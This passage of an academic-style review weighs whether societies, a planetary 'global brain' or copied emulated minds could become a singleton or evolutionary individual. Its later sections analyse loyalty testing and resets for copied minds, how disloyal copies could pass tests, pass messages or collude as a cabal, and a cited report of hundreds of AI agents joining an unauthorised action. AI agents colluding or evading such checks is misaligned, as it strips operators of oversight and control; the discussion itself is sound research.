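The objection seems weaker for states than for most other groups, because states have borders and armies, and most people are citizens of only one. McShea himself allows that measurements might show a nation state to be more or less of a unit than people imagine, and he admits that his judgements here come from impressions rather than data. A singleton covering all of humanity would have no foreigners for its members to form ties with, but they would still belong to many overlapping groups inside it. It would therefore lack the neat nesting of cells in organs and organs in bodies.

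### Growing is not reproducing

McShea's most important objection is about how selection acts on societies. Following the biologist Leigh Van Valen, he distinguishes three modes of selection. The right-hand column below gives a human counterpart for each.

| Mode | How one variant replaces another | Example from nature | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | It lasts longer | A microbe that survives hard times in a protective cyst | A state that outlives its neighbours |
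| Growth | It becomes bigger | An aspen that spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems | An empire that absorbs its neighbours |
| Reproduction | It leaves more offspring | Most animals | A society that founds new societies |

All three modes act on every organism, but McShea argues that only reproduction is likely to build complex adaptations such as eyes or a division of labour. Reproduction allows many trials at once. If a thousand animals have ten young each, selection can act on ten thousand new individuals in one generation, and sex can combine useful mutations from different parents. An aspen can improve if a mutation makes one stem grow faster, but the improvement spreads only as fast as that one plant can grow. An individual that merely persists can improve only through lucky changes to itself, one after another.

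Human societies sometimes reproduce. Bands split, and European states founded colonies that became countries. But McShea thinks that most societies have never had a daughter society, and that successful ones succeed mostly by spreading. If so, selection on whole societies would be too slow and weak to turn them into individuals.

If that is right, Carmel's figures on size are evidence for the wrong mode. Most of his record-holders were kingdoms and empires that grew through conquest, unification and increases in their own populations. His table shows that societies can grow enormously, but it does not follow a line of parents and offspring, since Egypt was not the offspring of Uruk, nor China of Persia.

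Nejad Kourki considers this the decisive objection. Natural selection in the usual sense acts on populations of things that reproduce, so a society can be a unit of selection only if it reproduces as a society. He accepts that people now depend on each other more than ever, but dependence among a society's members doesn't show that the society itself can reproduce.

He also draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who doubts that selection between groups did much to shape hunter-gatherer societies. Each community met only a few others, and communities lasted a long time, so there were few opportunities for selection between them. Yet people adapted quickly to new places, which suggests that something else produced those adaptations. Sterelny objects to counting population growth and immigration as a community's reproductive success, because a tree is not fitter just because it has more cells.

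Defenders could respond by relaxing the definition. Carmel cites the biologist Eva Jablonka, who argues that societies can become more complex simply because their members change how they behave. In her view, a cultural transition does not require some people or societies to leave more offspring than others. This would also explain why human societies have not followed the usual order of events. In bodies and insect colonies, the first specialists are reproductive, such as egg cells or queens, and appear in groups of a few hundred. Human societies of a few thousand people already have specialised crafts, but even societies of a billion have no reproductive caste.

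Jablonka may well be right about how societies change. But a theory of transitions is useful because it explains how selection produces a new reproducing individual, and Nejad Kourki argues that the theory loses this explanatory power if a society can qualify without reproducing. McShea allows that human societies might become individuals by some other route, and only questions whether it would make sense to call that change by the same name.

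No one seems to have settled the factual question. McShea admits that his view of how societies evolve is also impressionistic, and that a proper test would need data on how often both societies and organisms grow, split and die out. Even so, human societies would have to split surprisingly often to resemble honeybee colonies.

### Jobs and bodies

McShea's other objections concern the changes a transition normally causes in the parts of the new individual. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, and many ants and other colonial animals have a body built for one task. People, by contrast, specialise by learning and can usually learn something else. McShea's example is the occasional fireman who becomes a piano player. Carmel agrees that human specialisation is reversible, but points out that a society with thousands of occupations is still very different from one in which everybody does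 nearly everything.

Reproductive specialisation may be especially important because it could make other kinds of specialisation possible. McShea describes a model by Carl Simpson in which a colony that starts from a large sample of ordinary members is likely to include some defective ones. If only a few members reproduce, the new colony can avoid most of these defects, and the others are free to specialise. Simpson found this pattern across thousands of social and colonial species. Corals have no special reproductive members and almost no division of labour, while bryozoans, tiny colonial animals that live in water, have members specialised for reproduction, feeding and defence.

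McShea argues that almost any small group of humans would include some women and could found a new society. This seems to contradict Carmel's claim that people have been inseparable since the first cities, but the two are partly talking about different abilities. A random group of office workers could have children together but probably could not grow enough food or make medicines. By Michod's measure, their counterfactual fitness outside their society would be much lower than their fitness within it. But McShea thinks people, unlike our cells, can still physically survive alone in the wild.

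Parts also tend to lose components that the whole makes unnecessary, which McShea calls a complexity drain. A free-living single-celled organism may need tentacles, flagella and other structures to find food and move. A skin cell has fewer such structures because the body feeds and moves it. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and workers in some insect species have lost their ovaries.

Human brains seem to have become smaller in the last few thousand years, and some scientists think that people have domesticated themselves, which in other mammals can leave adults with juvenile features. McShea finds neither conclusive. The effect of caesareans on later births might be a better example for the view that a transition has begun, since it makes people slightly less able to reproduce without a complex society, but this effect is tiny compared with the loss of an ovary.

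### Does a larger society need more control?

Carmel claims that control over individuals grows as societies become more complex, and this is the prediction most relevant to a singleton. Nejad Kourki traces the idea to the nineteenth century, when Herbert Spencer and Lewis Henry Morgan argued that social progress brought more structure and less freedom for individuals or small communities. He worries that people who think this is a law of nature will accept a loss of freedom they could have prevented.

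That is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't make the prediction false. His historical evidence is more directly relevant. He cites *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), in which David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that some early societies, including the earliest cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, became large and complex without much control from above. If they are right about even one of these cases, a large society does not have to be tightly controlled.

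It is hard to know how people governed the ancient cities of the Indus Valley and Ukraine, which left no readable records. A few exceptions could also coexist with a general tendency towards more control. But biology gives no reason to think that larger populations need central control, since honeybee colonies and animal bodies restrain their parts mostly without it. A rise in population therefore does not show that a single top-level agency is forming.

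### Where the trend leads

For a singleton, the relevant measure is the share of humanity that the largest state governs, not the number of people in it. China, the most populous state, grew about tenfold between 1500 and 1982, from just over 100 million people to one billion. The world's population grew from roughly half a billion to about 4.6 billion over the same period, so China held about a fifth of humanity at both dates and came no noticeably closer to including everyone.

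The number of states has not fallen lately either. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because colonial empires broke up. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, and notes that each followed a world war. Neither has had the power over its strongest members that a singleton would need.

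Trade and international agreements connect states much more closely than in 1500, and Carmel suggests that all of humanity might now count as one network. So Bostrom's trend is real in the sense that people cooperate on a larger scale than before, but it is much weaker as evidence that one agency will end up in charge. Bostrom doesn't rely on the trend alone. He also thinks that better surveillance, communication or artificial intelligence could make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography could make some kinds harder to create.

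The trend therefore supports the possibility of larger governments, and perhaps eventually a single one, but it gives little reason to expect a new Darwinian individual. A world state that formed by absorbing or uniting the others would have spread by growing, as an aspen does when it covers a hillside, and it could do so without ever producing another society like itself.

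## The global brain: proposals for a planetary organism

Some thinkers have argued that people and the communication networks between them are becoming the nervous system of one planetary organism. This global brain hypothesis differs from proposals for a world state, which would unite people through government. A planet could be an organism in Godfrey-Smith's self-maintaining sense even if it had no daughter societies. But a singleton needs an agency in charge, and a well-connected planet might not have one.

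### From the social organism to the noosphere

Herbert Spencer made one of the best-known early versions of the comparison in his essay *The Social Organism* (1860). He likened roads and railways to blood vessels, and telegraph wires to nerves. He also saw an important difference, which is that an animal's feelings depend on its nervous system, whereas in a society every member can feel and the society as a whole cannot. Spencer concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way round.

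The planetary version dates from the 1920s. Vidal (2021), in *What is the Noosphere?*, traces it to lectures the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky gave in Paris, and to his discussions there with the palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the mathematician Édouard Le Roy. Teilhard and Le Roy proposed that a thinking layer, the noosphere, was forming on top of the biosphere. Teilhard, also a priest, expected the noosphere to end in a godlike state he called the omega point, while Vernadsky understood it in purely material terms. The biologist Julian Huxley complained that Teilhard had not made clear whether the noosphere was the thinking people themselves or the body of thought in which they live.

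In *World Brain* (1938), H. G. Wells proposed something more practical, a permanent world encyclopaedia that specialists would keep up to date and libraries everywhere could hold on microfilm. He hoped it would give people a common understanding of the facts. Wells also campaigned for a world state, but the encyclopaedia would only have informed people.

### Turchin's metasystem transition

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin described a general process that he called a metasystem transition. Several copies of a system, perhaps with small differences, join into a larger system with a new mechanism that controls them. Copies of the larger system can later join under a further level of control.

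Many of Turchin's examples concern behaviour. An animal that can move does better if it can control its movements in response to its surroundings. Control over such responses gives it reflexes, and control over reflexes lets it learn by association. Control over associations produces human thought, and control over thought produces culture. He also held that a new level of control makes the level just below it multiply and diversify. For instance, a body can use many more kinds of muscle once it has nerves to coordinate them, and the extra muscles then make better nerves more useful.

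*Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) describes how Turchin applied the idea to society, which he regarded as a "super-being" controlled by its culture. He predicted that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and that nations would form a single world government. Turchin, who knew Soviet totalitarianism at first hand, insisted that this integration would depend on individual freedom and creativity.

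William Powers, who developed a theory of control in psychology, denied that societies have control systems. He required a control system to have a goal, a sensor, a way to compare the sensor's reading with the goal, and a means of acting on the difference, as a thermostat does. He thought a society has none of these parts of its own, because only its individual members have goals and perceptions.

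Heylighen and Campbell use a looser test. They count as social control any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their society than they otherwise would, so both courts and market prices qualify. This definition seems reasonable for studying societies, but it makes a metasystem transition much easier to find, since a world with no single agency at the top could pass the test.

They also point out that Turchin's examples from behaviour are poor guides to society. Nerve cells and muscles already depended on the same animal when a new level of control appeared over them. People and states start as similar, independent rivals for the same resources, which makes uniting them much harder.

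### Strengthening useful links

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, has worked out in most detail how a global brain might function. Learning strengthens the connections that the brain uses successfully and weakens the others. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a plan that Heylighen developed with his student Johan Bollen to treat hyperlinks the same way. If many readers went from page A to B and then to C, the web would gain a direct link from A to C, and links that nobody followed would fade.

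No one had applied these rules to the whole web when Heylighen wrote, but he noticed that something similar was already happening. People often link from their own pages to others they find useful. These links help strangers find the same pages, because Google's PageRank method ranks a page higher if many others link to it, especially if the linking pages rank highly themselves.

Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, and the ants that follow it add more scent, so good routes attract more ants while poor ones fade. Heylighen calls this quantitative stigmergy because the trace ranks options that already exist. In qualitative stigmergy the trace creates a new option, as when a wasp adds a cell to a nest and gives the next wasp somewhere to build. Volunteers do much the same when they extend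 each other's articles in an online encyclopaedia.

The most ambitious part of the theory is about the shared environment, or medium. Heylighen's example is a path across a field. At first, animals shape the path by trampling the grass. Once there is a good network of paths, each animal changes it very little, but the paths largely determine where the animals go. Heylighen says the medium has then become a mediator. Human tracks similarly developed into roads with lanes and traffic signs, which keep drivers out of one another's way. He expects the internet to develop the same way, and eventually to control its users' interactions so that they benefit one another as much as possible. He puts the transition at around 2040, by extrapolating the acceleration of innovation.

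The first half of this account is convincing, since search engines work by pooling the choices of many people. The step from guiding people to controlling them is much weaker. Ants from one colony have little to gain by misleading each other, but website owners soon learned to create thousands of worthless links to push their own pages up the rankings. Heylighen thinks stigmergy avoids the usual problem of defection because users do not compete with the medium, but they do compete with each other through it, and cheats can also benefit from the traces that help honest users.

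Heylighen accepts that the internet grew too fast to develop efficient institutions, and that this left its users with information overload and cybercrime.

### A society that produces itself

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, makes the case that world society is already something like an organism. He takes his list of functions mainly from the systems theorist James Grier Miller, who thought that every living system, from a cell to a society, needs the same basic subsystems. Some of the correspondences are:

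| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in materials | Eating, drinking, breathing | Mining, harvesting, pumping |
| Converting them | Digestive system, lungs | Refineries, processing plants |
| Distributing them | Blood circulation | Transport networks |
| Defending against intruders and renegades | Immune system | Police, courts, army |

A list like this cannot show that society is alive, because a large factory also takes in materials, processes them, moves them around and employs guards. Heylighen therefore uses a definition of life by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who call a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that produces its own components. People and machines produce more people and machines, so society seems to qualify. Only world society produces all its own components, apart from raw materials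 and energy, because individual countries import people, goods and knowledge.

Under this definition, an organism does not have to reproduce. Heylighen remarks that nobody would deny that a childless aunt is alive. He also argues that society does not need a skin of its own, because the Earth's crust and atmosphere already protect it, much as a borrowed shell protects a hermit crab.

A childless aunt is a fair counterexample to the claim that every living thing must reproduce. But her parents did reproduce, and selection on her ancestors shaped her organs, whereas world society has no such ancestry. Self-production is also weak evidence of cooperation. If the world split into two warring blocs, they would still produce all its people, food and weapons between them, so world society would still be autopoietic.

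Heylighen thinks human society is more like a sponge or slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone, than a tightly integrated beehive. He cares more about whether it is useful to model society as a superorganism than about whether it strictly is one.

### Stewart's manager

John Stewart, an Australian evolutionary theorist, gives defection much more attention in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000). He argues that cooperation could bring enormous benefits at every level of life, but that it often fails to evolve because cooperators do not receive enough of the benefit they create. His solution is a manager, a powerful agent that can punish cheats and reward cooperators.

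The earlier example of two groups of ten shows how this could work. One more cooperator adds 5 offspring to its group but gives up 1 of its own. The ten members share the 5 equally, so the cooperator gets back 0.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off. Suppose a manager takes 2 of the 5, gives 1 to the cooperator and keeps the other. Each member still gets 0.3 from the remaining 3, so the cooperator ends up 0.3 better off, and the manager gains too. A penalty of more than 0.5 on every defector would also make cooperating the better choice. None of this requires the members to be related.

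Stewart thinks that even a selfish manager can promote cooperation, because a manager that lives off its group has a reason to make the group productive. His examples include human rulers and the RNA that may have managed the proteins of early cells. He also allows for internal managers, such as the genes that every cell of a body carries, so a "manager" can be little more than a set of rules that all the parts share. Without this extension, the theory would fit badly with honeybees and animal bodies, where no central agent does most of the policing.

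Stewart applies the same reasoning to the whole world. A country that cuts its pollution pays the full cost, while every other country shares the benefit. Countries that disarm, or companies that refuse to exploit weak regulation, face a similar problem. A global manager could reward those that cooperate and punish those that don't. It would need about as much power as Bostrom's singleton to do this to the strongest states.

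Such a manager would have no outside rivals to keep it efficient or honest. Vidal describes Stewart's answer, a "vertical market" in which suppliers would develop and sell laws, taxes, education systems and other parts of government. Better policies could replace worse ones without competition between worlds. But somebody would have to enforce the contracts and keep the market open, and the obvious candidate is the global manager that the market is supposed to discipline.

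### Competition among the cooperators

In 1995, Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell reached a more cautious conclusion than Heylighen did in his two papers of 2007. They begin with trees in a forest, each of which grows tall to escape its neighbours' shade. The trees all use resources on height that they wouldn't need if they all stayed short, but a tree that stayed short on its own would get hardly any light. Races like this are most likely between parts that are similar and need the same things.

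In bodies and insect colonies, shared genes and limits on reproduction restrain competition among members. Heylighen and Campbell look mainly to shared culture to restrain it among people. Because people tend to copy the majority, groups stay different, and groups whose beliefs encourage cooperation can outcompete the rest. But people still compete within every group for their own and their families' benefit, so unlike sterile worker ants, they remain "profoundly ambivalent" about cooperation.

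The culture that unites a group can also set it against outsiders. In an earlier survey of theories of group conflict, Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine found that the most widely endorsed principle was that an outside threat creates solidarity within a group. This may help explain how nations formed, but humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. Heylighen and Campbell doubt Turchin's prediction of a world government mainly because they see no obvious process of selection between whole worlds.

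Large societies rely on four kinds of social control, none of which is sufficient by itself.

| Control | How it works | Weakness in a large society |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | People punish cheats they know | Most people never meet |
| Internalised restraint | Moral or religious beliefs restrain people even when no one is watching | Beliefs diverge |
| Law | Officials enforce explicit rules | It needs too many enforcers if people have no other reason to obey, and those in charge can abuse their power |
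| Markets | Competition makes it unprofitable to demand too much | Contracts need enforcement, and prices can boom and crash |

These controls can also work against each other. A close-knit team may protect a colleague who breaks the rules, because exposing a member of the group feels disloyal. The same person can also face different demands from religion, law, the market and friends.

Heylighen and Campbell see a general trend towards greater integration, and they thought the young World Wide Web might help beneficial beliefs spread across the world. But they reject Turchin's claim that society is already a superorganism, and expect integration at the world level to be "long and difficult". Even so, they think designing and implementing a workable world government should be humanity's highest priority.

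Their objections apply to most of Heylighen's later proposals too. Faster communication helps people who already want to cooperate, but it does not remove the advantage of defecting, and it can help rival groups organise as easily as it helps humanity unite.

### What recent proposals measure

Recent versions of the idea make more use of the theory of major transitions. Vidal resolves Huxley's complaint by giving the noosphere two meanings. It can mean either a planetary superorganism with all 20 of Miller's subsystems or only the ten subsystems that process information. He finds 14 of the 20 in an essay Teilhard wrote in 1947, and reproduction is among the six missing.

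That count shows how far Teilhard took the comparison with an organism, but it is not a measurement of the planet. Vidal says more about which functions exist today. Satellite navigation systems give the whole planet a common clock. The "decider", the subsystem that controls all the others, is largely missing because there is no global government. Humanity also cannot hold the Earth's temperature steady, which every warm-blooded animal does for its own body. Vidal therefore thinks humanity should develop basic regulation before hoping for a planetary mind.

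He describes the noosphere as a major transition now under way, but offers no test to distinguish such a transition from ordinary globalisation. He also recognises that there are no rival noospheres for selection to act on. Besides Stewart's vertical market, he suggests letting alternative global futures compete in computer simulations. This might help people choose better policies, but choosing between simulations is planning, not natural selection.

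Jacob and Pourdavood (2025) use more data in *Evolutionary principles shape the health of humanity as a planetary-scale organism*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They study the "total human ecosystem", meaning humanity with its technology, culture and economy. They map population, paved roads, undersea cables, mobile phone subscriptions and internet access, and discuss how these have grown over the past century. The maps show that people have become far more connected.

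The biological part of Jacob and Pourdavood's conclusion rests entirely on analogy. They compare the growth of roads and cables after rapid population growth to the development of a mammal's brain, which first produces nerve cells and then connects them. Their claim that humanity had "maximized its population" before further growth came from connections is premature, since the world's population is still rising. We would expect cheaper cables and phones to make the network denser whether or not an organism is forming.

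Jacob and Pourdavood acknowledge that it is speculative whether their model describes a living entity and unclear how natural selection could work on a single planet, so they emphasise the system's persistence instead. They also object to matching institutions with organs. Calling the United Nations the planet's immune system, they argue, is like saying that a bacterium has an immune system because a protein in its membrane can distinguish inside from outside. The same objection applies to Heylighen's comparison with the police and army.

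They also argue that the internet has no sense of self at a planetary scale, so social media mostly amplify individuals and particular groups. They hope a shared human identity could develop and make long-term planning easier, perhaps with artificial intelligence helping people find and organise what humanity knows. In *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, McDougal (2025) goes further, suggesting that the Earth may acquire a planetary brain powered by artificial intelligence, "if we are lucky and diligent and clever enough".

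Peter Corning also wants humanity to make a transition, but in *The Next Major Transition* he writes that it is "not even close" to meeting all three conditions he takes from the biologists Toby Kiers and Stuart West: aligned interests, mutual dependence and effective curbs on cheating. These resemble the conditions that West and colleagues set for a completed transition. Maps of roads and cables provide indirect evidence of mutual dependence and little evidence of the other two.

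### Would a global brain be a singleton?

The internet is the closest thing to a global brain that exists today. It joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, and most of humanity uses it. The networks pass each other's data along because they all use the same protocols. No ruler had to force them to, since a network using different protocols would be cut off from the rest.

This resembles Bostrom's self-spreading moral code. But the internet's protocols determine only how computers exchange data. They do not control taxes or territory, and they cannot stop a war, since both sides can keep using them while fighting.

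In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. Governments, however, can block websites within their borders or shut down local networks, and many do. The internet has therefore connected people across the world without replacing states as the highest authorities over them.

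Better integration of information would not change this by itself. Even with perfect search and translation between all languages, two nuclear powers could still disagree, with no higher authority to settle the dispute. Heylighen's mediator would be a singleton only if it gained enough control that no state or group could defy it or build a rival. He expects hierarchies to decline as the global brain develops, so any singleton that emerged would probably be the leaderless kind Bostrom describes.

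A singleton could also exist with very little integration. A world dictatorship might forbid its provinces to communicate with each other and require each to report to the capital. A superintelligent machine might prevent wars but leave people in scattered villages with almost no contact. Either would need enough information to detect threats, but its subjects would not need to share it with each other.

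An old experiment that Heylighen and Campbell describe illustrates the difference. Groups of five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand they could make together. In some groups, everyone could communicate with everyone else. In others, four members could communicate only with the fifth, who acted as a hub. The hub groups did best, even when the least able member was the hub. The fully connected groups came second and, over repeated games, drifted towards using a hub.

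Heylighen and Campbell suggest that this advantage explains why nearly all human organisations have coordinators, and warn that coordinators have the best opportunities to enrich themselves. Five people sharing cards are a very small model of the world, and they all wanted the same result. The person at the hub could collect information and suggest an answer, but could not make anyone obey. A global brain with such a hub would have a coordinator, but would become a singleton only if the hub could also enforce its decisions on states that wanted something else.

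## Artificial minds as parts: copied minds and human-AI pairs

To enforce its decisions on everyone, a hub would need officials it could trust. Human officials take bribes, change their minds and favour their friends. If minds were software, a hub that found one honest official could make a thousand copies.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, works out what might follow from whole brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reliably reproduces its behaviour. Nobody has built one, though a 2008 technical roadmap suggested it might be feasible by the middle of this century. An emulation could do almost any mental job, and its owner could copy it like any other file.

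Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive as individuals, and that they would make a singleton easier to form.

### Why copies that accept deletion would win

People are rested and interested only part of the time, and they do their best work then. The owner of an emulation could save its state at such a moment. For each short task, the owner could start a copy from that state, delete it when the task was done, and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, one copy could first learn what the job required, and later copies could start from its saved state.

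Deletion would also let a superorganism experiment with education. It could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the most successful copies as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could test software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery in the same way, even though most of these changes would damage the mind. Some improvements would work only on the mind they were developed for, so one lineage (all the copies descended from one emulation) could build up a lead that others couldn't imitate.

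An emulation that wanted to live would try to escape this treatment, while a member of a superorganism would go along with it. That difference matters because copying would be cheap, so employers would keep adding copies until wages barely covered the cost of running them. If an ordinary emulation could earn $1.00 an hour on a given amount of hardware and a member of a superorganism could earn $1.20, superorganisms would keep adding members as long as the hardware rented for less than $1.20 an hour. Once the rent passed $1.00, ordinary emulations could no longer earn enough to keep running.

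A government could forbid mass deletion, but Shulman doubts that the ban would last if other countries had no such rule, since an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks. He also describes a war in which one side can destroy the other with a first strike but will lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Although this would be a catastrophe for people, he argues that it would be no worse than everyday deletion for a superorganism, because it could soon replace the members it lost. Recovering from a 90% loss requires a tenfold increase, which takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if each takes three weeks.

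Some people might accept such a life. Shulman points to a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He admits that the question is about someone's successor, not a copy running alongside them. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death. A few volunteers would be enough, because copies of one productive person could make up a very large workforce.

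### A saved state as a germ line

A new copy has the loyalties the original had when its owner saved it. Before relying on a saved state, the owner could put copies of it through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspect the software directly. Experience might still change a copy's values, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state.

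Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of becoming disloyal on each working day. Without resets, about 22% of copies would be disloyal after 250 days. With a reset every evening, the share would never rise above 0.1%.

Resetting does much of what a bottleneck and a germ line do for an animal. Every copy in the group starts from the same saved state, so the copies begin identical, and any changes in a working copy are lost when it is reset. In one respect the saved state is better protected than a germ line, because egg and sperm cells descend from cells that divided and sometimes mutated, whereas a stored file can stay the same indefinitely.

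However, Shulman's methods for raising productivity would weaken this protection. If the owner saves a copy after it has learned a job, the saved state will include anything else that changed in the meantime, just as a plant's seeds can inherit a mutation from a growing shoot. Letting a superorganism's members learn more therefore gives their values more chances to drift. Choosing the most successful copies as templates would also select for any trait that gets a copy chosen, including a talent for passing loyalty tests.

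Resets also limit how long disloyalty lasts without making it arise less often. If 0.1% of a billion copies became disloyal each day, there would be a million disloyal copies every evening. They would have little time to organise, but a police officer who forgot everything each night would need written records to follow a case. A disloyal copy could use those records to leave messages for later copies, much as ants guide one another with scent trails.

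If the tests missed a flaw in the saved state itself, every copy would inherit it, as every cell of the body inherits a mutation in the egg. Rivals might outcompete a superorganism with such a flaw, but otherwise only better testing would find it.

### Police and inspectors

Shulman suggests that a government could copy a tested state billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police, possibly with one officer for every other resident. Such a force could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or copying emulations without permission. It could protect a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime equally well, because resetting the officers preserves whatever loyalties they start with.

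He then considers two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own lineage. Both would like to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's agents looking around its laboratories. Shulman's solution is a joint inspection team with copies from both lineages. The team would work like this:

1. The inspectors run inside a program whose code anyone can read and which protects them from tampering. Both sides can check what information reaches them.
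2. They can send only short, public messages, so they have little opportunity to pass on secrets in code.
3. Each inspector has an independent way to alert the world to a violation.
4. The team regularly returns to its saved state, which erases anything else it has learned.

A state could then let the inspectors go anywhere without worrying that they would reveal how to attack it. Shulman thinks a singleton could result if more and more superorganisms joined. The members would not have to share any goals beyond the treaty, which fits Bostrom's view that a singleton can contain agents with very different aims.

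The inspectors help more with detecting violations than with enforcing the treaty. If one of two equally armed states breaks the treaty, the inspectors can warn the other that it is in danger, but the warning doesn't make the first state stop. The arrangement would become a singleton only when the joint force was stronger than any member that might defy it, and members would have to hand over that much power while they could still refuse.

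They might have good reason to do so, because in an unregulated market a superorganism that fell slightly behind might soon be unable to pay for its hardware. Competition would push every lineage to try risky alterations, even ones that might damage its sanity or change its values. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, likewise argues that only a singleton could prevent evolution from leading to a terrible outcome. But Shulman points out that competition might already have made the emulations' values quite inhuman before they agreed to stop it. He therefore recommends choosing and training the first emulations with great care. On his account, superorganisms reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a singleton with bad values.

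This last step, from several superorganisms to one singleton, would be egalitarian in Queller's sense. The lineages would be unrelated, and each would keep its own saved states and go on copying itself. Policing would hold them together, without anything like the shared inheritance that ties a mitochondrion to its cell.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman cites, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that minds need to share values to get them. He also thinks sharing values would have greater drawbacks than Shulman assumes.

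Hanson first notes that values today are well integrated within one brain, less so within a family, and much less within a species. A firm or a team can also demand more loyalty than a nation can. So even if emulations made it easier to share values, he would expect the groups that share them to grow somewhat, but not to cover the world.

He also questions whether an owner could keep a mind's values constant while the rest of the mind changes. He reads Shulman as treating values like a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind knows and does, parts that adapt to different circumstances will also come to want different things. Finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of resources.

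Using one central mind and many brief copies would avoid this, but copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The mind that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. Breeding for even more loyalty would probably make human minds worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting them to loyal teams for a very long time.

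Finally, Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way, a risk similar to the starvation farmers have long faced. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from stealing from their members or enslaving them. Once that legal system existed, applying it among copies of the same mind would cost little extra.

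In a later addition, Hanson concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He thinks these copies would coordinate a bit more easily, but he sees no reason for this advantage to extend to larger scales.

Hanson's argument about the market is convincing, because Shulman shows that accepting deletion could be profitable, but not that one lineage would be best at everything. An animal's cells specialise despite sharing the same genes, and a superorganism could also make specialists from one template. But an animal doesn't pass on to its offspring the changes its liver cells undergo. A superorganism that followed the same rule would lose its specialists' discoveries, which is the drawback Hanson describes.

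His argument from scale is weaker. Past organisations could not copy an adult mind, so we can infer little from their limits about groups that could. A whale's body keeps far more cells cooperating than there are people on Earth, because the cells start out almost identical.

His reply also does little to weaken the case for Shulman's treaty. The treaty requires only each lineage's own police and inspectors to share values, not the whole population. Their work probably changes more slowly than that of engineers or traders, so frequent resets would do less harm. Contracts need enforcement too, because a copy that had agreed to end when its money ran out might refuse when the time came. Hanson is probably right that markets would not turn the world into one superorganism, but a group of separate superorganisms might still create a singleton by agreement.

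### What copies do and don't share

Even two perfect copies can have conflicting aims from the moment of copying. If the original wanted to be rich, each copy wants to be rich itself, so the two want different outcomes when there is only one fortune. Both sides of this debate, however, mostly treat a copy's loyalty as something it has from the start and may later lose.

Shulman's partial answer is that an emulation that cares equally about two future copies will want them to care equally about each other, so it has a reason to arrange this before copying. Afterwards, the copies' interests diverge. If one gives something up to help the other, it remembers the loss but not the benefit. A copy that learns from experience could gradually become less generous, even if it still agreed that helping was best for both.

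Copies also share weaknesses. If an argument, a bribe or a software fault corrupts one officer, it will probably corrupt every officer started from the same state. Identical officers would also be bad at catching each other's errors of judgement, since they would tend to overlook the same evidence. A human police force is more varied, which makes it harder to command but also harder to corrupt all at once.

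The greater worry for a singleton may be copies that remain perfectly loyal to each other. Among honeybees, selection favors policing only if the workers are not too closely related. A police force of identical copies would be more closely related than any family of bees. If its members cared most about their own lineage, they would be an armed cabal in Leigh's sense, with little reason to report each other and good reason to act together against everyone else.

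Shulman's joint teams deal with this better than his uniform police, because each inspector works beside others from a rival lineage and can raise the alarm alone. Like workers in a hive with many fathers, the inspectors have different enough interests that they watch each other. This protection would disappear if they found a way to gain together at the expense of the states that sent them.

Present-day AI systems are also easy to copy and reset, so the question doesn't depend on emulation. In a report for the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an unauthorised action. The case is a reason to doubt that agents which cooperate readily with one another will also serve the people who run them, although these agents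 were not emulations with tested loyalties.

A superorganism of copies would pass some tests of a new individual more easily than others. Its members would gain by joining, and resets would restrain defection. But a copy that escaped could rent its own hardware and work for itself, at least until competition drove it out, and it might make further copies. In a harsh market, its fitness outside the group would be low but not zero, whereas a liver cell has no fitness outside the body.

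### People and AI on the model of the complex cell

Shulman's copies are close relatives, so each superorganism would begin as a fraternal group. Paul Rainey, who worked on the experiments with bacterial mats, argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that two very different partners, a person and an AI system, could become one evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell. Carmel and colleagues, who edited the collection that includes his paper, place it among the more speculative contributions.

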